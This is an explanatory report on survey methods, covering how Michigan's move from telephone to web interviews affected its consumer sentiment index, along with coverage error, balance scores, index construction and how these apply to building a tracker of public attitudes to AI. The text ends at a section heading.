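When Michigan's staff moved the survey from telephone to web in 2024, they kept the questions and the schedule of repeat interviews. They estimated that the move still lowered the index by more than 6 points. Economists disagree about the size of the drop and about why the index has since fallen further behind similar measures.

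Changing the survey method can change who researchers are able to sample. Telephone surveys miss people without a telephone, and web surveys miss people without internet access. If the missing people think differently from everyone else, the result has a *coverage error*. The method also affects who agrees to take part, because someone who hangs up on strangers may still answer a letter. Even the same person may answer differently by telephone than on the web, which is called a *mode effect*. Weighting can partly correct for who takes part, but not for a mode effect.

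### Michigan's methods since 1952

Hsu lists the methods behind the official figures:

| Period | Source of the sample | How people answered |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 – December 1977 | Homes in randomly chosen areas | In person |
| January 1978 – July 2012 | Random landline numbers | By telephone |
| July 2012 – December 2014 | Random landline and cell phone numbers | By telephone |
| January 2015 – June 2024 | Random cell phone numbers | By telephone |
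| Since April 2024 | Random postal addresses | On the web |

The survey's samples changed a good deal during its 46 years of telephone interviewing. Hsu classified respondents' counties by how they voted in the last three presidential elections. The share of Americans living in consistently Democratic counties is 8 to 10 points higher than the share in consistently Republican ones. That difference averaged only 3 points in the landline samples from 2000 to 2012 and 22 points in the cell phone samples. It is under 10 points in the web samples, so by this measure they resemble the country better than either kind of telephone sample. A more accurate sample can still disrupt a trend, because the mix of respondents has changed.

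### The four-month phase-in

By 2024, interviewers had to dial more than 90 numbers and work for over three hours to complete one interview. At that rate, 600 interviews a month required more than 54,000 calls. Michigan's staff had experimented with web interviews since 2010, and from 2017 they ran a monthly web survey alongside the official telephone survey.

The survey moved from telephone to web over four months. A quarter of the interviews were on the web in April 2024, half in May, three-quarters in June and all of them from July. If web interviews lower the index by 8 points, a phase-in like this lowers it by another 2 points each month. Users avoid a sudden break, but the index still ends up 8 points lower. Each step is also well below 4.8 points, which the University of Michigan's *Sentiment inches up, consumers remain downbeat* (2025) gives as the smallest statistically significant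 monthly change in the index. On a chart, the phase-in would be hard to distinguish from a gradual loss of confidence.

The phase-in cannot explain all of the index's fall that spring. MNI's *Phased Transition To U.Mich Survey Collection Should Minimize Impact* reports that the index fell from 77.2 to 67.4 in the preliminary May results. If phone and web scores differ by 8 points, the extra web interviews would account for only 2 of those 9.8 points. In the University of Michigan's *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024), Hsu likewise attributes most of the decline from April to May to a real downturn in people's views.

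The move to the web removed the interviewer and also changed how respondents were selected. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki, the web survey asks for the adult in whose name the home is owned or rented. This rule probably favours parents over grown children who live with them, which may be one reason web respondents in the transition months tended to be older than telephone respondents. Older people are also less optimistic about the economy in both modes, so some of the drop could come from who answered. Hsu lists interviewers, the presentation of questions and sampling as possible causes, and says research to separate them is continuing.

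### What a high correlation leaves out

Michigan's main evidence that the two methods are comparable is a correlation of 0.97 between the telephone and web versions of the index. A correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, but not whether their levels match. If three telephone readings are 60, 70 and 90 and the web readings are 50, 60 and 80, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every web reading is 10 points lower.

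Of the three main indices in Michigan's results, the index of current conditions had the highest correlation between telephone and web readings, 0.98, but its web readings were consistently lower.

Even for monthly changes, 0.97 leaves some room for disagreement. If both series have a standard deviation of 14 points, the gap between them has a standard deviation of:

*14 × √(2 × (1 − 0.97)) ≈ 3.4 points*

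In a typical month, the gap would therefore be about 3 points wider or narrower than its average, partly because of sampling error.

For the question about expected income, the correlation was only 0.14. Since 2017, between 22 and 29 percent of telephone respondents had expected their income to stay the same. On the web, the share ranged from 18 to 62 percent. Hsu notes that people who see the options on a screen may be more likely to choose a middle one. The correlation was low because this preference varied so much; a constant preference would not have had that effect. Hsu does not explain the variation, but the staff were adjusting the web survey's design during those years, which may have contributed.

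Redesigning the income expectations question might have brought the web answers closer to the telephone ones, but Michigan's staff kept the wording because they wanted to alter the questions as little as possible. The move to the web still changed the measurement, so Hsu advises users to interpret income expectations separately before and after it.

Balance scores were much more consistent, mostly with correlations above 0.9. One reason may be that extra middle answers leave the score unchanged if they come equally from both sides. If 45 percent of answers are favourable and 35 percent unfavourable, the score is 110, and it is still 110 if 10 points from each side move to the middle. But an AI tracker that published only the share of concerned people would report a fall from 35 to 25 percent. Pollsters therefore need to take particular care when changing the mode of questions with a middle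 option, such as Pew's "equally" concerned and excited.

### How large the drop was

In October 2024, the economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated that the switch had lowered the index by 8.9 points. They compared individual respondents from April to June 2024, when Michigan was using both methods, with a model of this form:

*sentiment = starting level + gap × online + effects of personal traits + chance*

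*Online* is 1 for web respondents and 0 for telephone respondents, and the gap is the difference between them that remains after adjusting for traits such as age. The adjustment matters because the two groups were not random halves of one sample. According to an extract in Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024), people aged 65 and over had a 52 percent chance of being in the online group, more than twice the chance for people aged 18 to 24.

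Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* reports that Michigan's own analysis found a 6.6-point difference. Leer's *UMich Transition to Online Surveys Breaks Time Series, Challenging Interpretation* attributes that figure to Michigan's April announcement. But the announcement gives only correlations, so the figure may come from the technical documents Michigan released with it.

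The two estimates are compatible. Ricottone's *The effect of online interviews on the University of Michigan Survey* gives a standard error of 2.39 points for the larger one, so the gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points. Hsu called the differences between the modes minor, but even the smaller estimate, 6.6 points, is more than Michigan requires for a significant monthly change.

Both sides also agree that the trends are similar and that the gap is mainly in answers about the present. Cummings and Tedeschi estimated that web interviews lowered current conditions by 18.7 points and expectations by only 2.6, a drop that could be due to chance. Given each part's weight in the index, current conditions account for about four-fifths of the total drop. Hsu attributes the lower readings of current conditions to the loss of a friendly interviewer. The Conference Board's confidence survey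 offers some support, because its move from mail to web in 2021 had a fairly small effect and neither mode uses an interviewer. But a friendly interviewer should also make people more cheerful about the future, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Cummings and Tedeschi also found a large increase in missing answers, and suggested that web respondents were less engaged or less willing to justify their opinions. Michigan reports that the reasons people commonly give correlate above 0.96 between telephone and web. Both findings can be true if fewer people explain themselves but those who do give much the same reasons. An AI tracker would still lose information, because researchers need those explanations to learn what people mean by "AI".

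Cummings and Tedeschi recommended adding the estimated gap back to the index. Michigan already adds a constant every month, and has since the early 1970s, to correct for a 1950s change in sample design. This time the staff declined because the gap differs between questions and no single method would suit every user. Leer also objects to a single correction, arguing that each demographic group and region would need its own. Leer is chief economist at Morning Consult, which sells a competing index, but the point is reasonable.

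Even so, Michigan could have published an adjusted headline index beside the unadjusted one, with a margin of error. Users can adjust the index themselves from the individual interviews, but few people who see it in the news will.

### Twenty-five points too low?

The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (June 2026) estimated the understatement at 25 to 30 points, more than half of the May reading. It compared Michigan's index with the Conference Board's, daily surveys by Morning Consult and Rasmussen, and daily indices of the tone of news and social media. Its model treats a movement in the Michigan index as error if the movement persists and does not appear in the other measures.

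The economists did not give the model the date when Michigan changed its method, but the estimated error, which had averaged roughly zero, began to grow consistently in early 2024. It was about 10 points just after the switch, close to Cummings and Tedeschi's estimate, and then more than doubled.

A constant mode effect can't explain that growth. The Chicago Fed also doubts that web interviewing is the main cause, because nearly all the other measures use online data too. It suggests that the survey method may have interacted with the topics the survey covers. But Morning Consult asks Michigan's five index questions on the web and has not shown the same decline, which counts against that explanation. Differences in who takes part, the rest of the questionnaire or its layout seem more promising explanations, but nobody has yet shown which of them matters.

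Morning Consult accounts for 93 percent of the composite index, so the comparison is largely between two surveys. Morning Consult (2026) reported a 22-point gap in January 2026 and concluded that Michigan was wrong. The gap shows that the surveys have diverged, but not which is more accurate. If Michigan's sample had picked up a real loss of confidence that Morning Consult's missed, the model would still count it as Michigan's error.

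Other sentiment surveys can also have methodological problems. The University of Florida's *Methodological challenges prompt reassessment of Florida consumer sentiment trends* (2025) warns that such problems may have affected the university's state index since April 2025. In November 2025 that index stood at 76.9, compared with 51 for Michigan's national index.

### Whether May 2026 was a record low

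In May 2026, Michigan's index fell to 44.8, below the previous official low of 50.0 in June 2022. In July, Hsu responded to the suspicion that the new method had produced the record low. The experimental web survey had given 46.3 in June 2022, so May 2026 was still lower when both readings came from the web.

This comparison rules out the switch from telephone to web as an explanation, but the difference is only 1.5 points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, especially since the earlier web samples, as Hsu notes, were much smaller than the official ones. Sentiment in May 2026 was about as low as in June 2022, but not clearly lower. The University of Michigan (2026) reported a rise to 49.5 in June 2026, which was slightly too small to count as a significant change.

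Whether a telephone survey would also have shown a record depends on the estimate of the gap:

| Source of the estimate | Gap | May 2026 in telephone terms | Below the 50.0 of June 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and telephone readings for June 2022 | 3.7 | 48.5 | Yes |
| Michigan's reported estimate | 6.6 | 51.4 | No |
| Cummings and Tedeschi | 8.9 | 53.7 | No |

Hsu's report does not mention the Chicago Fed, and the comparison with 2022 cannot settle the larger dispute because it assumes that the web survey measured sentiment the same way in both years. If something else has been pulling Michigan's web results down since 2024, it would have lowered the May 2026 reading but not the 2022 reading.

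Seven years of parallel interviews did not prevent this dispute. A new tracker that may later change its method should therefore make its parallel samples large enough to measure the gap in level between the two methods, and keep part of the old survey running after the switch. The European Social Survey's *ESS Strategic Plan published* describes a large overlap in the 2025/26 round, when half the sample in each country is interviewed in person and the other half answers online or by post. Everyone moves to answering online or by post in 2027/28. However, once the in-person interviews end, researchers can no longer tell whether the gap is changing.

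### People without internet access

People who are not online can judge their household finances as well as anyone, but they cannot use a chatbot, and most of what they know about AI comes from other people and the news. The way an AI survey contacts people is therefore closely related to what it measures. Pew has had a similar problem with its long-running question about internet use, since a web-only survey would find that everybody uses the internet. Pew Research Center's *Internet use* shows that Pew asked by telephone until 2021, switched to web and mail in 2023, and added the telephone again in 2024. Its chart marks the change with a vertical line.

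Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has compared attitudes to AI among people surveyed online and by telephone. In the summer of 2024 it surveyed 4,947 adults online and separately telephoned 200 people who rarely or never use digital services. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports that 39 percent of the online sample expected AI to affect them personally for the better, compared with 17 percent of the telephone respondents who had heard of AI. But 43 percent of each group expected AI to have a positive effect on society.

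Only 77 people in the telephone group answered these questions, so chance alone makes the 22-point gap uncertain by about 8 points either way. The two groups appear to agree about society, but they could differ by about 11 points. DSIT also warns that how people were surveyed may have affected their answers. If interviewers make answers more favourable, as they seem to in Michigan's survey, the real gap in personal expectations could be larger.

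The size of a coverage error depends on how many people are missing and how much they differ:

*coverage error = share of the population missing × difference between those covered and those missing*

When Michigan moved to the web, 91.2 percent of Americans had an internet subscription, so roughly 9 percent could be missing. If 40 percent of people online trust AI and 20 percent of the others do, a web survey finds 40 percent. The correct figure is 38.2 percent, so the error is 9% × 20 = 1.8 points. An error that stayed the same would not affect the trend, but either factor can change:

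| Situation | Trust among all adults | Trust in the web survey |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 38.2% | 40.0% |
| 5 of the missing 9 percent get internet access and keep their views | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| Access stays the same, but trust halves among people without it | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| The pollster adds a paper version that reaches everyone | 38.2% | 38.2% |

The survey shows a fall that did not happen in the second row and misses a real one in the third. These errors would probably develop over several years, too slowly to distort a monthly change. Adding a paper version would make the survey more accurate but would immediately lower the published figure by 1.8 points.

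A web survey can largely miss a few groups even in a country where almost everybody is online. DSIT (2026) found that 95 percent of British adults had used the internet in the last three months, but only 46 percent of those aged 85 and over had. Fifty-nine percent of all adults had used generative AI, compared with 8 percent of the oldest group. Weighting by age would not fully solve this, because an 87-year-old who answers a web survey is probably not typical of 87-year-olds.

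### People who have access but do not answer

The same formula applies to people who ignore the invitation, who far outnumber those without internet access. Michigan's staff expected only 3 percent of new invitees to respond. If trust in AI is just 2 points higher among people who respond than among people who don't, the error is 97% × 2 = 1.9 points, slightly more than the error from everyone without internet access. Weighting can remove only part of this error, because a letter about an AI survey may appeal more to people interested in AI, whatever their age or education. The invitation could reduce this risk by describing the survey as one about technology and everyday life.

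Offering more ways to answer also helps. Of the 5,022 people in Pew's 2025 reference survey, 2,331 answered on paper and 342 by telephone, according to eMarketer's *US Adults Who Are Dependent on Smartphones for Internet Access* (2026). Together, these two groups made up 53 percent of respondents, far more than the share of Americans without internet access, so many of them could presumably have answered online.

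DSIT writes to random addresses, as Michigan does, but also sends paper questionnaires to some households that have not replied, particularly those in deprived areas and those where everyone is probably 65 or older. At least one person responded in 25 percent of households. The paper version leaves out some detailed questions about how people use AI because the questions are too complicated to lay out on paper. A tracker's core questions would have to be simple enough for both versions.

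Other AI surveys have found different ways to include people without internet access. NatCen, a British research institute, used the web and then the telephone for a study of attitudes to AI in 2024. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* used a panel that gives people without internet access a tablet and a free connection. This lets everyone answer in the same mode, but people who receive a tablet may stop being typical of those who are offline. Telephone and paper avoid this problem but introduce mode effects. NORC's *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (2024) notes that additional modes can reduce coverage errors but also introduce new errors.

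For a new AI tracker, the best compromise is probably a web survey with a paper version offered from the first month. Both let people answer without an interviewer, so the mode effect between them should be fairly small. The staff should also publish whether each person answered on the web or on paper, and watch whether the share of paper answers changes.

### Opt-in samples

Researchers cannot calculate the coverage error of an opt-in sample. DSIT's online sample in 2024 came from Cint, a company that supplies survey respondents. The researchers set quotas for age, gender, social class, ethnicity and region so that the sample matched the population on those traits, but no quota covered how comfortable people are with technology.

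That omission probably matters. *Digital Skills and Employer Transparency* (2026), a study of 26,415 workers in the European Union, links digital skills to more positive attitudes to AI. If people who sign up for online surveys have better digital skills than others of the same age and class, an opt-in sample will make the public look more favourable to AI than it is.

This bias can also grow or shrink as survey companies recruit from new websites, lose members or change what they pay them. A pollster who buys interviews from these companies may not know about such changes. A tracker that can afford only an opt-in sample should ask a probability sample the same questions once or twice a year, to see whether the gap between the two samples' results is changing.

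### Answers written by AI

Online surveys also risk collecting answers that no person wrote. Someone could use an AI system to complete many questionnaires for the payments, and a genuine respondent could ask a chatbot to explain their answer for them. Opt-in surveys that pay for each questionnaire are more exposed. Michigan's letters contain a PIN, which makes it harder to answer many times but does not stop an invited person from using a chatbot.

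In a survey about AI, such answers could directly distort the result. Suppose a chatbot fills in 3 percent of the questionnaires and expresses trust in AI in 80 percent of them, while 40 percent of real respondents do. Measured trust would be 1.2 percentage points too high. If the share of machine-written questionnaires rose from zero to 3 percent over two years, measured trust would grow even if nobody had changed their mind. A new version of the chatbot that answered differently could then shift the series again.

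Even people who choose the other answers themselves may have AI write their answers to the open questions. Frequent AI users are probably the most likely to do this, so the tracker would lose their own explanations first. Polished text is poor evidence of AI use, because some people write well and a chatbot can imitate careless writing. Comparing web answers with paper and telephone answers would be a better check on the overall results, though it could not identify individual cases.

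Pollsters may eventually use AI systems as interviewers, which would make telephone surveys cheap again. But people who distrust AI might be the most likely to hang up.

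## Combining the answers into one number

Each month, Michigan's staff combine about a thousand people's answers into one index, using arithmetic simple enough to check by hand. An AI tracker could easily copy the arithmetic, but the resulting number would be meaningful only if the questions measured the same underlying attitude.

### The Michigan formula

The staff start with the balance score of each question, its favourable percentage minus its unfavourable one, plus 100. A score of 200 means that everybody answered favourably, 0 that everybody answered unfavourably, and 100 that the two sides are equal. The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers then rounds each score to a whole number and combines them:

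*index = (sum of the five scores ÷ 6.7558) + 2.0*

Here is an invented month:

| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Balance score | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household finances, past year | 27.4% | 46.8% | 80.6 | 81 |
| Household finances, next year | 30.2% | 29.9% | 100.3 | 100 |
| Country, next twelve months | 24.5% | 61.2% | 63.3 | 63 |
| Country, next five years | 30.8% | 53.4% | 77.4 | 77 |
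| Time to buy household items | 25.1% | 60.4% | 64.7 | 65 |

The rounded scores add up to 386. Dividing by 6.7558 gives 57.1, and adding 2.0 gives an index of 59.1. Without rounding, the index would have been 59.2. A 10-point change in one score moves the index by about 1.5 points.

In 1966, the base period, the five scores added up to 675.58, so dividing by 6.7558 turns that total into 100. The average score that year was about 135, so 100 is a high standard. If favourable and unfavourable answers were equal on every question, the total would be 500 and the index would be 76. The preliminary reading of 55.7 for December 2026 means unfavourable answers outnumbered favourable ones by about 27 points on the average question.

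The 2.0 corrects for changes that Michigan's staff made to the sample design in the 1950s. They added no constant before the last quarter of 1972, except in the first quarter of that year. They then added 2.7 through November 1981 and have added 2.0 since. The same answers would therefore have produced an index 0.7 points lower in December 1981 than in November. The Surveys of Consumers' *Standard Dataset Public Codebook* lists only the 2.7 and 2.0 constants, so anyone using it to recalculate the index for 1966 would get 102.7 instead of 100. A new tracker needs no such constant at first, but its staff should keep a dated public list of every correction they make later.

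### An index from Pew's readings

Pew's question about concern and excitement is the easiest one to turn into an index, because there are already six readings. With "more excited" as the favourable answer and "more concerned" as the unfavourable one, the 2021 score is 18 − 37 + 100 = 81. Dividing each score by the score in the base period and multiplying by 100 gives the index:

| Survey | Balance score | Index, November 2021 = 100 | Index, December 2022 = 100 |
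|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 81 | 100.0 | 105.2 |
| December 2022 | 77 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| July–August 2023 | 58 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| August 2024 | 60 | 74.1 | 77.9 |
| June 2025 | 60 | 74.1 | 77.9 |
| June 2026 | 57 | 70.4 | 74.0 |

Choosing a different base changes every figure in the column and the size of each movement in index points, but not the order of the readings or the percentage change between any two of them. Both versions fell by about 25 percent between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and by about 30 percent over the whole period.

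December 2022 is a better base than 2021 because Pew reworded the question after 2021. If 2021 were the base, every later reading's difference from 100 would include any effect of the rewording. With December 2022 as the base, only the 2021 figure has this problem.

Readers may also mistake 100 for a neutral score on either base. Americans were already more concerned than excited in 2021, and an even split would give an index of 123 on the 2021 base and 130 on the other. Setting 2027 to 100 would similarly make that year's mood look normal, even if it was gloomy.

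Percentage changes in the balance score also depend partly on an arbitrary constant. The formula adds 100 only to avoid negative numbers. If it added 200, Pew's scores would have gone from 181 to 157, a fall of 13 percent instead of 30, with the same answers. The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers reports percentage changes in its monthly results, so the problem affects those figures too. An AI tracker should publish the balance score itself, in which 100 always means an even split, and report changes in points.

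Some comparisons do need a common scale. In *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn put the Michigan, Conference Board and Gallup indices on one chart by subtracting each index's average for January 2021 to February 2025 and dividing by its standard deviation over the same period. This removes the difference in units, but the results now depend on the choice of period, as they did on the choice of base.

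### What the balance score leaves out

Suppose 10 percent of people have a favourable view of AI, 50 percent an unfavourable one and 40 percent neither. The balance score is 60 (10 minus 50, plus 100). If 30 percent are favourable, 70 percent unfavourable and nobody is neutral, the score is also 60. But the second public has three times as many supporters of AI and no undecided people. This difference would matter to a politician, so a tracker should always publish the percentages along with the score.

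The two cases also differ in sampling error. Pinto, Sarte and Sharp (2015), in *Learning About Consumer Uncertainty from Qualitative Surveys*, derive the variance by counting each favourable answer as 1, each unfavourable one as −1 and everything else as 0. On the scale of the balance score, it is:

*variance = 10,000 × [(f + u) − (f − u)²] ÷ n*

Here *f* and *u* are the favourable and unfavourable shares, as fractions, and *n* is the number of respondents. The variance is largest when people split evenly between the two extremes, because the score then depends most on who happens to be in the sample. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is 4.1 points for the public with many neutral people and 5.7 points for the public with none.

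For Pew's June 2026 reading, *f* is 0.09, *u* is 0.52 and *n* is 3,488. The term in square brackets is 0.61 − 0.185 = 0.425, so the variance is about 1.22 and the margin of error is 2.2 points. This assumes a simple random sample. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for a single percentage, compared with about 1.7 for a simple random sample of the same size. Widening the balance score's margin in the same proportion gives about 2.3 points.

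The score of 57 is hard to distinguish from the previous year's 60. If the 2025 reading was equally precise, the margin of error on the change is about 3.3 points. Pew also rounds its percentages, which can shift each score by up to a point. The 19-point fall between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 is far too large to be explained by sampling error or rounding.

### When questions can be added together

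Adding up the answers to several questions makes sense if the answers move together for a common reason. In the Michigan survey, that reason is usually the economy. When employers start laying people off, more respondents say that their finances have worsened, that they expect worse times for the country, and that it is a bad time to buy major household items such as refrigerators.

Michigan's record mostly supports adding the answers together. The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Components of the Index of Consumer Sentiment* lists yearly averages for current conditions and expectations from 1961 to 2025. The two moved in the same direction in 47 of the 64 years from 1962 to 2025 and in opposite directions in 14. In nine of those 14 years, one of the two changed by less than 2 points. The clearer exceptions include 2009, when current conditions fell by 4.1 points and expectations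 rose by 6.8.

With AI, the same cause could push the answers in opposite directions. Suppose AI systems improve over two years. More people find them useful, so the balance score for AI's effect on their own lives rises from 95 to 115. But more people also think the systems can replace workers, so the score for AI's effect on the country falls from 80 to 60. The sum is 175 both times, so the index would not change even though opinion had changed a great deal. If this were the usual pattern, the difference between the two scores would be more informative than the sum, because it would show how powerful people think AI has become.

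Earlier work cited in *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) gives reason to expect something like this. It separates three questions that researchers often treat as one: whether people will use AI themselves, whether they will hand decisions to it, and whether they think it is good for society. The bookkeeper would answer yes to the first question and no to the third.

Flanders and Nungsari also analysed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 national samples to a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer across the combined samples and among the leading predictors in each one. Such optimism might be the common reason an index needs behind its answers, but an index that mainly reflected how people feel about science could fall because of a vaccine scandal. A tracker could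 check for this by including one question about science and technology in general and seeing whether the AI answers merely follow it.

### Reporting two indices

The simplest alternative to a single number is to publish two, as Michigan does for current conditions and expectations. The current conditions index has two questions and a divisor of 2.6424, while the expectations index has three questions and a divisor of 4.1134. The staff add 2.0 to each result. In the invented month, current conditions are 57.3 and expectations are 60.3. The two divisors add up to 6.7558, the headline index's divisor, so the headline index is a weighted average of 39 percent current conditions and 61 percent expectations.

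In November 2025 the headline index fell by 2.6 points, which was within the margin of error, according to Michigan's release *With end of shutdown and worries over high prices* (2025). But splitting the index revealed a statistically significant fall of 7.5 points in current conditions, while expectations rose slightly. A monthly change in either part must be at least 6 points to be significant.

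An AI tracker should probably ask separately about the respondent's own life and the country, because opinion seems to differ between the two. For example, the Philadelphia Fed's *It's You, Not Me* (April 2026) reports how far 2,632 employed adults agreed, in December 2025 and January 2026, that AI was affecting their own job and career opportunities, and that it was affecting the job market overall. It subtracts the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed, and calls the result a *diffusion index*, which is a balance score without the added 100.

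| Group | Own job | Job market |
|---|---|---|
| All employed respondents | −20.0 | +49.9 |
| High school diploma or less | −34.7 | +33.7 |
| Postgraduate degree | +1.0 | +60.8 |
| Construction | −41.3 | +39.5 |
| Information, professional and business services | +7.0 | +58.5 |

Treating the whole sample as a simple random sample gives each figure a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 70-point gap between them is too large to be sampling error. Averaging the two would give +15, which doesn't describe people's views of either their own job or the job market.

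In these groups the two figures rise together. Postgraduates see more effect on both their own jobs and the job market than people with a high school diploma do, perhaps because they come across AI more often at work. This does not show that the two figures would also move together over time. People who see AI changing their own jobs may always be more likely to see it changing the job market, even in a year when national opinion about their own jobs stays the same and opinion about the job market jumps. The Philadelphia Fed runs its survey quarterly, so its researchers could find out by repeating the questions.

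Another limitation is that both statements use the word "affecting", which covers a promotion as well as a layoff. The figures therefore measure how widely people think AI's influence has spread, but not whether they welcome it. To use the figures in an index of favourable and unfavourable views, a pollster would need to ask everyone who agreed whether the effect was good or bad.

Adding questions together looks more reasonable within the national half of a tracker. Pew has asked twice what AI will do to the number of American jobs over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, while the share expecting more stayed at 5 percent, so the balance score fell from 41 to 34. The score for excitement and concern fell from 60 to 57 over the same period. Both scores fell, but two readings are very little evidence, and the three-point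 fall could be due to chance.

The index's two components, current conditions and expectations, are each less precise than the whole. Pinto and colleagues calculated average margins of error for 1978 to 2014, when Michigan interviewed about 500 people a month. They were 3.5 points for the headline index, 4.3 for current conditions and 4.2 for expectations. Adding up the five answers makes sense only if they are related, but that also limits how much precision the extra questions add. Someone who is gloomy about one thing tends to be gloomy about the others, so a few extra pessimists in the sample lower all five scores at once. If each question had a typical variance and the correlation between any two answers were 0.3, an index from 500 people would have a margin of 3.6 points. If the answers were unrelated, the margin would be 2.4 points.

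### Letting the answers set the weights

Michigan's formula gives all five questions the same weight, but it can still give some subjects more weight than others. Pinto and colleagues found that since about 2000, respondents' answers about the country's next twelve months and its next five years had increasingly matched. The more alike these answers are, the closer the formula comes to counting one opinion twice. The third and fourth draft questions for an AI index could have the same problem, because they differ mainly in their time horizon.

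*Factor analysis* finds such overlaps by looking for the smallest number of underlying attitudes that can explain which answers go together. It also estimates how strongly each question reflects each attitude. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 644 people's reactions to 20 statements about AI, 12 positive and 8 negative. On a measure of fit where anything above 0.90 counts as good, a model with a single attitude scored 0.63. A model with two attitudes, one towards AI's benefits and one towards its dangers, scored 0.85, and it reached 0.93 after the researchers removed four statements and made some smaller adjustments. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.48. The questionnaire's original designers advise against adding all the answers into one total.

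The participants were volunteers recruited through social networks, and 65 percent had been to university, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. *Attitudes towards AI* instead treats the statements in its scale, the ATTARI-12, as reflecting one general attitude, while allowing for smaller differences between thoughts and feelings. But *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* reports that in a Chinese version of the scale, the positive statements formed one group and the negative ones another.

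Part of the split between hopes and fears may come from the question format. Some people agree with almost any statement, so they endorse both, which makes the two attitudes look more independent than they are. A tracker could reduce the problem by asking people to choose between a favourable and an unfavourable answer, as Michigan does. Even so, the evidence is against a single AI index, and it fits Quinnipiac's finding that many Americans are both excited and concerned.

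*Item response models* also estimate how hard each question is to agree with. Suppose 60 percent of people would trust an AI system with a recipe and 20 percent with their bank account. The model treats the bank account as a harder test of the same trust and can place each person on a scale according to which tests they pass. This works well if the questions measure a single kind of trust. But if people judge recipes by the system's competence and bank accounts by the company's honesty, the model is comparing answers about different things.

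Weights from either method also make it harder to compare the index over time. Suppose the score for AI's personal effects is 110 and the score for its effects on the country is 60. With equal weights, the average is 85. If researchers re-estimate the weights a year later and get 40 percent for personal effects and 60 percent for the country, the average falls to 80, even though nobody has changed their answer. Keeping the weights fixed would avoid this, but they would go out of date as people's ideas about AI changed.

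Equal weights within each of the two indices are probably best for the published figures, because anyone can recompute the figures and the weights never change on their own. Statistical weights are more useful for an unpublished yearly check of whether the questions still belong together. They can also bring in questions that the headline index leaves out. Barnes and Olivei, in *The Michigan Surveys of Consumers and Consumer Spending*, summarised a broad set of Michigan's questions and found information that the five-question index does not contain.

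### Building a series from irregular questions

All these methods need the same questions in every round. Most existing data on AI come from questions that pollsters asked two or three times and then dropped. Political scientists had the same problem measuring American opinion on government policy. Stimson (2017), in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*, used 154 questions asked between 1952 and 2016. If pollsters had asked every question every year, there would have been 10,010 results. There were 3,308, so about two-thirds were missing.

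Stimson's solution is to compare each question only with itself. If support on one question falls from 50 to 45 percent, the ratio of the two readings is evidence that the underlying mood has fallen by a tenth, whatever the question's usual level. Suppose one pollster asks about trust in AI's advice in 2024 and 2025 and finds 40 and then 36 percent. Another asks about AI's benefits in 2025 and 2026 and finds 60 and then 51 percent. No question covers all three years, but the ratios can be chained together:

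| Year | Calculation | Estimated mood |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | set to 100 | 100.0 |
| 2025 | 100 × 60/51 | 117.6 |
| 2024 | 117.6 × 40/36 | 130.7 |

With many questions, the algorithm averages all the ratios available for each year. It works backwards from the last year, then forwards from the first, and averages the two results, because either direction alone would give too much influence to the years where it starts. It also smooths the series to reduce sampling noise, and gives more weight to questions that follow the common movement closely. To set the weights, it calculates the series with provisional ones, measures how well each question correlates with the result, adjusts the weights to match, and repeats until they stop changing.

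The method has done well in tests. Stimson generated an artificial opinion series, created five invented questions by adding random error to it, and recovered the original with correlations between 0.983 and 0.999. This was an easy test because the questions contained only the common opinion and sampling error. Comparisons using real data are more informative. On six questions about public spending that the General Social Survey had asked in every round, Stimson's series correlated at 0.986 with one from conventional factor analysis. Its correlation with an item response estimate of American policy mood, which used partly different questions, was 0.78. *Estimating the Political Center* (McGann 2014) presents another item response version that also works when most questions are missing in most years.

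For AI, this approach could fill in some of the years before a new tracker begins. It still needs questions whose wording stays the same, because a ratio between answers to differently worded questions means little. By Stimson's definition, Pew's 2021 question about concern and excitement is a different question from the one Pew has asked since. The series could therefore reach back to 2021 only if another question was asked in the same words in both 2021 and a later year.

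Ratios also magnify changes in small numbers. Stimson's usual scoring drops the neutral answers and takes the favourable share of the rest. With that scoring, the score for Pew's question fell by 48 percent, from 28 in December 2022 to 15 in June 2026, whereas the balance score fell by 26 percent. A few questions with very low favourable shares could therefore exaggerate changes in the whole series.

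A series built this way also captures only what the questions have in common, which can be a small part of what they measure. When Stimson combined eleven polling organisations' figures for President Trump's approval rating in 2017, one common movement explained 88 percent of the variation. For the diverse questions behind the policy mood series, the figure is typically in the high 30s. Questions about chatbots, jobs, regulation and catastrophe are probably closer to the policy mood questions.

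## Whether existing AI surveys agree about the trend

If two questions measure the same attitude, their results should rise and fall together, even if one is always higher. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*. Michigan's index has tracked similar measures poorly since 2024, which is one reason economists now distrust its level.

Checking whether AI surveys agree about the trend requires questions that a pollster has repeated in the same words. In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. In September, 64 percent told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly, as Labow reports. The two polls had different samples and wording, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that Americans were growing more patient with AI.

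Only a few series meet this first requirement, and they seem to disagree. Three show opinion worsening between 2025 and 2026, while answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement have hardly changed since the summer of 2023.

### Eleven people a day

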